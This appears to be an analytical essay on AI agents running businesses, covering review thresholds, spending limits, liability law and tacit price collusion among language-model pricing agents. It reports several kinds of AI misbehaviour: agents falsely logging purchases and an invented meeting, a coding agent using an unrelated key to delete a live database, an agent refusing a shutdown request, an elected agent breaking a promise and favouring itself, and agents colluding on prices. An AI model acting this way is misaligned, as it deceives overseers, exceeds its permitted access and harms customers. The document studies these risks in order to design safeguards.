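In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents much larger mandates. One agent, Luna, received a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the shop's chief executive. Early revenue was only $2,000, according to the trade article *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It later tried to solve a problem with spoiled tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches (Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

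Andon Labs' vending machines were profitable by late 2025. Its shop and café lost money at first because of rent and wages, then improved as newer AI models came out, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez. In September 2026 a visitor to the shop still found no customers and heavy losses, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That month Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to outside companies as a research preview. Pion gives agents access to email, phones, bank accounts and web browsers.

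The newest models do well in simulation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending business for a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Running a real shop means dealing with landlords, staff and people who lie.

Agents may also have become harder to fool. Before a Fortune conference at the start of June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. One of them sent a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which Vendo rejected (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But with dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson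 said that Vendo does a single task really well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

These trials suggest widening an agent's mandate one task at a time, because tasks differ in how much money they put at risk. A mistake with metal cubes costs the price of the cubes, but a lease costs money every month even if the agent does nothing wrong.

### When a human check pays for itself

Having a person check an agent's decision is worth the cost if:

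chance of error × loss from an error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its purchases wrong and a wrong purchase wastes the whole price. A reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review takes $2 of staff time. Reviewing then pays for any purchase above:

$2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = $200

The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Chance of error | Errors caught | Cost of review | Review purchases above |
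|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $2 | $200 |
| 20% | 50% | $2 | $20 |
| 0.5% | 50% | $2 | $800 |
| 2% | 90% | $2 | $111 |
| 2% | 50% | $10 | $1,000 |

An untested agent belongs nearer the second row. If the buyer can return a wrong item and lose only a quarter of the price, the threshold in the first row rises to $800.

Suppose a company's agent makes 900 purchases of $40 and 100 of $500 each month. Reviewing all of them would cost $2,000 and prevent an average of $860 of losses. Reviewing only the $500 purchases would cost $200 and prevent an average of $500 of losses.

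The rule assumes that large decisions are no more likely to be wrong than small ones, and an adversary can make that false. Suppose a foundation's agent awards 980 grants of $500 and 20 of $20,000, and gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong. If the errors fall at random, the average loss is $17,800. If fraudsters target only the large grants and win all 20, the error rate is still 2%, but the foundation loses $400,000.

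By the rule, checking a $20,000 grant is worth $200, so the foundation wouldn't spend $300 on confirming that the applicant exists. But if the application is certainly fraudulent, the same check is worth $10,000 when it catches half of such frauds. The foundation should therefore estimate the chance of error separately for large grants and for new applicants.

An adversary who knows the threshold can also stay below it. Fifty payments of $199 come to $9,950, and none of them would trigger a review. ITWeb notes that many small refunds can likewise add up to a substantial loss. Tracking the total for each payee helps, and so does checking a random sample of small payments.

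Reviewers also get used to saying yes. An executive at the software company Basware, writing in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, describes people who receive a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime and just click to approve them. NDTV Profit's *AI Agents Are Gaining Power. Who Governs Them?* has a similar warning. Neither article offers data. But if reviewers catch 5% of errors instead of 50%, the threshold rises from $200 to $2,000. The company in the earlier example would then pay $2,000 to review all 1,000 purchases and prevent only $86 of losses. It would do better to request 100 approvals that people read carefully.

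A company can measure how alert its reviewers are by mixing in a few requests it knows to be wrong. The Basware executive adds that reviewers need to know why a case has reached them and need the time and freedom to refuse.

### Limits that don't depend on a reviewer

A limit on an unsupervised agent works only if something other than the agent enforces it. Telling an agent to spend no more than $200 does little if its card allows $5,000.

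An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how an agent's access can extend far beyond its task. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's test environment when a login failed. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

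| Limit | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each purchase | A single huge loss | Many small losses |
| Cap on total spending | Losses above the total | Waste within it |
| List of approved payees | Payments to strangers | Overpaying an approved seller, or buying the wrong thing |
| Time limit | Later use of a forgotten mandate or stolen credential | Long commitments made before it expires |
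| Log | Nothing directly, but it helps people find and prove errors | Everything, until somebody reads it |
| Revocation | Losses after somebody notices | Money already spent |

A total cap also limits the damage from technical faults. If a payment request times out and the agent tries again without checking whether the first payment went through, it may pay twice. To work, the cap has to count future commitments. Otherwise, an agent with a one-week mandate and $500 to spend could sign up for a subscription that costs $100 a month for two years.

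Approved-payee lists are among the best protections against manipulation, because the bank rejects the payment if a hidden instruction leads the agent to pay a stranger. They also stop the agent from buying from new, cheaper sellers, and finding those sellers may be the reason for using an agent. They suit a factory with regular suppliers better than someone looking for a second-hand bicycle. The agent must not be able to edit the list or change the bank details of a supplier already on it.

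Logs should come from the payment system as well as the agent, because an agent's own records can be false. During Project Vend, Claude claimed for a day to be a person, and its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Vendo's notes listed purchases it hadn't made. Stojan reports that in a February survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

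An owner must be able to revoke an agent's authority without its cooperation, by cancelling its card or account directly. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused, which may have been right because the employee had no authority over it. A signed mandate can include the caps and expiry date, but the seller or bank still has to check that the user hasn't withdrawn it.

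Together these limits let the principal calculate the worst-case loss. With a cap of $200 a day and weekly payment checks, an agent can lose about $1,400 before anyone stops it. An attacker can't raise that sum by choosing better targets, so it is a safer guide to how much to delegate than an average error rate. The worst-case figure doesn't cover other harm, such as a deleted database or an illegal contract, which needs separate restrictions.

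These limits don't stop a supplier from steering the agent, because the £95 headphones are within the cap and come from a reputable shop. The user could ask an agent from a different company to repeat a sample of the searches and compare the results.

### Who answers to customers and regulators

On 30 October 2026 the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement through the DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explaining how existing law applies to personal AI agents and describing their current work. The central point, which Lewis Silkin quotes, is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators welcome personal agents but warn about fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They want businesses to consider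 how to disclose commercial interests behind a recommendation, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right.

The CMA had already told businesses, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The Financial Conduct Authority likewise holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for their agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

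Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once. The assistant's tasks can also change after launch. A shop might let an outside agent check the status of an order but want to assess a refund-request feature separately. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that contracts specify who approves such changes. It also reports that Meta amended its consumer terms for Muse after talks with the CMA.

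Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and concentrates on what companies should do before anything goes wrong. They should:

- assess the risks and restrict what the agent can reach
- keep people accountable, with human approval at important points
- test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards
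- give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly

The authority also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable before. It wants companies to check that their human oversight still works. A company that follows the framework will have better records and fewer accidents, but the framework doesn't determine who compensates a victim.

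The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company builds an agent on another company's model and the defect is in the model, both can be liable, and neither can exclude that liability in its terms and conditions.

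However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A person could have a claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but not if it wasted €300, because that loss is purely financial. PocketOS would have no claim for its business database, and neither would a researcher whose grant application an agent wrongly rejected. Contracts, consumer law and payment rules therefore still govern most losses from buying, selling and funding.

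### Should developers share the losses?

One argument for making the deployer pay for harm an agent causes is that the deployer controls the agent. It chooses the task, budget and permissions, and it can switch the agent off. It also earns the profit when the agent does well. The developer of a general model may not know that a customer has given the model a credit card and a shop to run. Victims also benefit from having one obvious company to claim against, as the passenger did when Air Canada blamed its chatbot.

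But a deployer can't retrain the model. If a model is too easily talked into giving refunds, every business that uses it has the same weakness, and each may lose too little to take the developer to court. Small businesses also have little power to negotiate terms. One large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

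Suppose 10,000 shops use the same model, and its mistakes cost each shop $60 a year, or $600,000 altogether. A spending cap would cost each shop $5 to set up and would halve its losses. The developer could also halve the losses by spending $60,000 to improve the model. Each side takes a precaution only if doing so saves it money.

| Who bears the losses | Do shops set caps? | Does the developer improve the model? | Total cost of losses and precautions |
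|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | Yes | No | $350,000 |
| Developer | No | Yes | $360,000 |
| Half each | Yes | Yes | $260,000 |

Sharing the losses works best here because both the developer and the shops can reduce them at a reasonable cost. If the improvement cost $100,000, it would still be worth making, since it would save $150,000 even with caps in place, but the developer would have no financial reason to make it because its half of the saving would be only $75,000. If the improvement cost $200,000, it would be better to leave the losses with the shops. The example also assumes that people can trace each loss to the model, which is hard without good logs.

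Lawmakers and industry bodies are moving towards shared liability. In October 2026 US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose both the builders and the operators of agents to civil and criminal liability, though it covers agents that hack other systems, not agents that make bad purchases. In India, according to Das (2026), in *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide*, the council's industry guide calls it "legally flawed" to choose between holding the user organisation liable and holding its suppliers liable. Under the guide, liability would depend on who hosts and controls the model, so a company that runs everything itself would carry most of it.

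A sensible arrangement would let consumers claim from the deployer, which could then recover part of the money from the developer if the deployer couldn't have found or prevented the fault. Small deployers would need a law to protect this right of recovery, because a contract could otherwise remove it.

Both the developer and the shop's operators contributed to Project Vend's losses. Anthropic attributed the discounts partly to how it had trained Claude, which only the developer could change. It also blamed missing tools, and the shop's operators were able to add a list of what each item had cost. Under terms like those Dickinson Wright describes, a shopkeeper using the same model would have had to pay for the losses from both causes.

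## What can go wrong when many agents act in the same market?

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose for the person or company it represents, but it doesn't prevent harm to others when agents do exactly what they were asked. For example, if a town's only two petrol stations each tell an agent to maximise long-run profit, and both agents learn to keep prices high, the owners get what they asked for while drivers pay more.

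### How economists measure collusion

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating. Experiments usually measure their success with a profit-gain index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each sets its own best price in a single round, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set every price. With a competitive profit of 10, a monopoly profit of 20 and an observed profit of 17, the index is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.7, so the sellers have captured 70% of the possible gain from not competing. A negative index can mean a price war or prices so high that customers have stopped buying.

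Collusion is hard to sustain because a seller can gain by undercutting the others. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market with four sellers whose products each cost 1 to make. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that drops to 1.50 on its own earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. If the rivals respond with competitive prices, everyone earns 0.08. The seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in each round of retaliation, so two rounds make the price cut unprofitable. High prices can last if each seller expects the others to retaliate.

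### From slow learners to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs could learn this without communicating. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that starts with random choices and gradually favours those that have paid best in similar situations. In markets with two sellers, the index reached 0.7 to 0.9. When one program cut its price, both charged low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

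The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle in a typical setup. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, so many economists doubted that the result would matter in practice.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

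Prices soon rose above the competitive level under both instructions the researchers tried. One instruction produced close to monopoly profits. The other added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and it lowered the index to about 0.55. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these instructions without suspecting that one would cost customers more.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

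The researchers repeated the main test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit index was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's, but customers still paid about 22% more than they would have under competition.

### More sellers and different models

Real markets often have more than two sellers, who may use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such differences often break collusion. In their tests with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, two agents told to care about long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three agents charged 36% more, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more.

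Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the increase to 10%, and giving one agent less market data than the other reduced it to 7%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely helped, because the smaller one followed the larger one's prices. Two short-sighted agents priced competitively. In the test by Fish and colleagues, however, telling agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit hardly changed prices, so a vague hint about impatience may not be enough to lower them.

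Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also found that a third seller weakened collusion without ending it:

| Model | Index with two sellers | Index with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The three-seller scores average only six runs per model, and Sonnet's varied widely between runs.

Lee's four-seller test of October 2026 is less reassuring. It used the cheapest model from each of four providers and ran every combination 20 times. When all the sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT showed no gain only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included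 Claude were less collusive.

The Claude model in that test, Haiku 4.5, scored 0.79 against three rivals, although Lee and Park had measured only 0.19 against two. Lee's agents saw the last 20 rounds and their own notes, whereas Lee and Park's saw the previous round's prices and their own total profit. The two teams also handled the model's reasoning differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap.

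Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents with different information and update schedules in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The number of sellers is therefore a poor guide to prices unless one also knows what their agents see and how often they act.

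Evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee's review describes a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. Other work found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun using generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to provide much public data. So far, collusion between language-model agents has been found only in laboratory experiments.

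### Why competition law fits badly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, rivals that merely charge similar prices don't break it unless other evidence suggests coordination. EU and UK law also covers looser "concerted practices", which still involve some contact between firms. The law works well when people agree first and then use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined a poster seller that had agreed with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon, and had set up its repricing software accordingly.

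The two petrol stations never made such an agreement. Their owners gave the agents ordinary instructions, and the agents watched only public prices. A court could hardly order a station to ignore its rival's prices, because matching a rival's discount is also how stations compete.

Plaintiffs have a stronger case when competitors feed confidential data into the same software. They can argue that the supplier is the hub of a conspiracy, though according to Mondaq this argument is far from certain to succeed. The US Justice Department challenged information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

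California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy or to coerce another party into adopting its prices. The law doesn't define coercion. It applies to public as well as private data, according to A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026).

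Two stations that subscribe to the same pricing agent might meet the definition, but they would still need to have conspired or coerced someone. If they used different agents, they might not share an algorithm.

The law also lets plaintiffs bring a case without first ruling out that the firms acted independently. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* says this makes cases much easier to bring, while A&O Shearman thinks most California courts already applied that standard. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

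New York and Connecticut have concentrated on housing. New York bans rent-setting software that uses data other than the landlord's own, while Connecticut allows the software to use public data. RealPage has challenged New York's ban on free-speech grounds, and the state agreed not to enforce it against the company or its customers while a court considers a preliminary injunction, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted*. A federal bill would presume an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, but it was still in committee early in 2026. The bill would probably not cover agents that only watch public prices.

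Several states also regulate prices based on a customer's personal data. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* treats these rules separately because they concern what a seller knows about its customers rather than its rivals.

Enforcers may not accept a company's ignorance of its agent's behavior as an excuse. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a company that fully understands its agent can still charge high prices without any agreement with its competitors.

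Regulators could test agents in simulated markets, though Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the test would have to copy the whole setup, including the data the agent sees. Deciding whom to blame would also be difficult, because a rule that punished the firm that raised prices could spare those that profited most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it.

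Marketplaces control which products shoppers see, so they could also give more prominence to sellers that cut their prices. This would make undercutting more rewarding.

### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents can also cause trouble by acting alike, even when none of them is acting strategically. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each have a 2% chance of misreading a safety notice and cancelling an order. If their errors are independent, about 20 agents will cancel, and almost never more than 40. If all 1,000 run on the same model and misread the same notices, usually none will cancel, but 2% of the time all of them will. The average is 20 in both cases, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. A seller could cope with 20 cancellations every time but might go bankrupt after 1,000.

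Experiments already show that agents can share habits. The models that scored Swedish grant applications agreed with one another more than with the experts, and an update to a shopping model could shift sales from one product to another. Agents can also copy each other. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite work in which unsure agents changed their choices when others seemed confident. They warn that agents in a prediction market might follow early prices and suppress minority views. A fund that divided its money by those prices would then mostly be following the market's first few traders. One remedy they suggest is to delay showing everyone's combined position.

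In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few models could misjudge the same risks and take similar positions, which would amplify a shock. It also said that trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority and other UK regulators issued a statement on agents that dealt with problems such as fraud and misleading recommendations, which can harm users individually.

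### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the two US market regulators described roughly this sequence:

1. The market was already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
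2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They didn't want to hold them for long, so they soon began selling too.
3. These traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth. Trading volume rose, although few people wanted to own the contracts, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price dropped by about 3% in four minutes, then fell further within seconds.
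5. The fall spread to individual shares. Many automated traders stopped trading because their own safety limits told them to. With few real offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.
6. At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price began to recover, but many individual shares took until about 3 pm.

The third step explains much of the speed. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though demand has not risen.

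Researchers still dispute how much the selling program was to blame for the crash, and some concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the fall but didn't start it. The programs were not copies of one another, so the crash shows how systems can react to each other, which is a separate danger from sharing a model. The two dangers could combine if agents built on one model all withdrew at once, but this is still a theoretical argument.

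### Can ordinary markets use circuit breakers?

A circuit breaker pauses trading after a sharp price movement, which can stop a feedback loop and gives people time to check whether anything has really changed. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. Separate limits pause individual shares. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Unlike in 2010, prices were falling because of real news, the pandemic, which a pause in trading couldn't change.

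Automated sellers of ordinary goods can fall into loops too. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered the same biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Apparently, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds. The listed price reached more than $23 million before somebody noticed. The simplest safeguard is a maximum price, which many repricing tools let sellers set.

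Stopping trade makes less sense for goods than for shares. Someone who has to wait 15 minutes to sell a share still owns it, but a family that needs heating fuel can't easily wait for a market to reopen. Exchanges can also coordinate a pause, while thousands of shops have no shared system for doing so. Sales of goods can be harder to reverse too. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices after the flash crash, but a grocer can't take back food that customers have eaten.

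Purchase limits often suit goods better. If a storm warning leads the agents of 2,000 households to order 12 bottles of water each from a shop with 6,000 bottles, the first 500 households get all of them. With a limit of three bottles per household, every household gets three. The separate currency that Tomašev and colleagues discuss could also slow the spread of a crash to ordinary businesses.

### Small advantages, repeated

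In Anthropic's office market, people with the stronger model got better prices. How such gaps grow depends on what people do with the money. A household that spends $20,000 a year through agents and pays 2% too much loses $400 a year, which adds up to $4,000 over a decade without compounding.

Differences in returns compound for a trader who reinvests everything. If one agent earns 3% on each round of buying and reselling and another earns 2%, after 100 rounds the first turns $1,000 into about $19,200 and the second turns it into about $7,200. A person might take years to complete 100 rounds, but Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to trade far more often than people can, so such gaps would grow sooner.

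Experiments have shown that unequal agents produce price gaps, but the idea that these gaps compound into lasting differences in wealth between people is still a forecast. It assumes the better agent can keep finding trades at the same margin, which competitors would normally reduce. In the Diagon simulation, where agents hired one another, wealth was more evenly spread with trade than without it.

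### An elected agent that hands out the work

Control over who gets to earn can matter as much as bargaining skill. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed six identical agents in a simulated world for 25 days. Each started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus a little for every call to its language model. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, which gave 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. The agents could also send messages, transfer energy and elect a leader.

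In half of the 12 main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the tasks. In the other half, the elections were the same but the leader had no such power, and the system assigned tasks at random. The researchers measured inequality as the average of the Gini coefficients for energy and for access to tasks.

Inequality was 0.085 higher when the leader controlled the work, with a difference of 0.122 in worlds run on GPT and 0.047 in those run on DeepSeek. The increase came mainly from energy, because leaders gave themselves more of the tasks. The result only just met the statistical threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. They also counted agents that had run out of energy as zeros, which raises the measured inequality.

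The leader's power also had benefits. Work went unassigned on about 2.7 fewer days on average, and the longest time any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter. A rule against allocators might therefore have made this small economy more equal but less productive.

One agent also promised another a task and first choice of category in return for its vote, but after being elected leader it gave the tasks to three other agents. It later admitted breaking its promise. When Zhang and Shang removed the penalty for running out of energy, transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1, but the agents kept competing for control of the tasks.

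We can't tell from twelve small worlds what would happen among companies or charities, but the results suggest that funders shouldn't let an agent that divides a fund apply to it. Human organisers face the same conflict of interest, as when the operators of Deep Funding added their own project to the list of candidates. A fund could have applicants' agents discuss the criteria, then have an agent with nothing to gain assign the money.

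### When a few firms supply the agents

Training a large AI model has a high fixed cost, while the cost of running an agent on it mostly rises with use. Some suppliers build their own models and others adapt someone else's. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether a supplier must own a model to make a good agent. If so, they expect the market for agents to become as concentrated as the market for models. Even with open access to models, suppliers with better private data could pull ahead.

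A dominant supplier of agents could charge more, or favour the shops that pay it. It could also affect competition in markets where it sells nothing. Lee's results suggest that the tendency to collude depends partly on the model, so one update might raise or lower prices at thousands of shops. If the same company supplied both the buyer's and the seller's agents, it might know the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price for the same deal. Neither customer could easily find out whether the company had kept the two figures separate.

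These are arguments about what suppliers could do, but the court fight between Amazon and Perplexity shows that a large platform will try to decide which agents may use it. That could narrow the choice of suppliers even if building an agent becomes cheap. Requiring suppliers to let customers move their preferences and records to a rival would make it easier to leave, though customers would still need a rival worth moving to.

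### Whether institutions still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and make choices, and also because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions would have less reason to respond to people's wishes.

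Individually sensible decisions could together make a government less dependent on its workers. A firm replaces staff with agents to cut costs, and its competitors follow. The government then collects more tax from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to keep workers content. The AI companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying, which makes the change harder to reverse. Political scientists similarly argue that states funded by oil revenue have less need for their citizens' consent.

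One objection is that people don't lose their rights when they stop being useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour, so their position doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. No modern society has tested whether votes and legal rights would hold without that dependence.

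Under present law, the money agents earn belongs to people or companies, so the early effect might be a shift of power from workers to owners, which taxes could partly correct. Later, owners could lose control in practice if those who stopped to review their agents' decisions fell behind competitors who did not.

The same could happen on a small scale in a foundation. Agents might write the applications, score them and check the final reports, and the foundation might stop hiring people who know the field. Its trustees would still have the legal power to overrule the agents, but no expert staff to advise them on when to use it.
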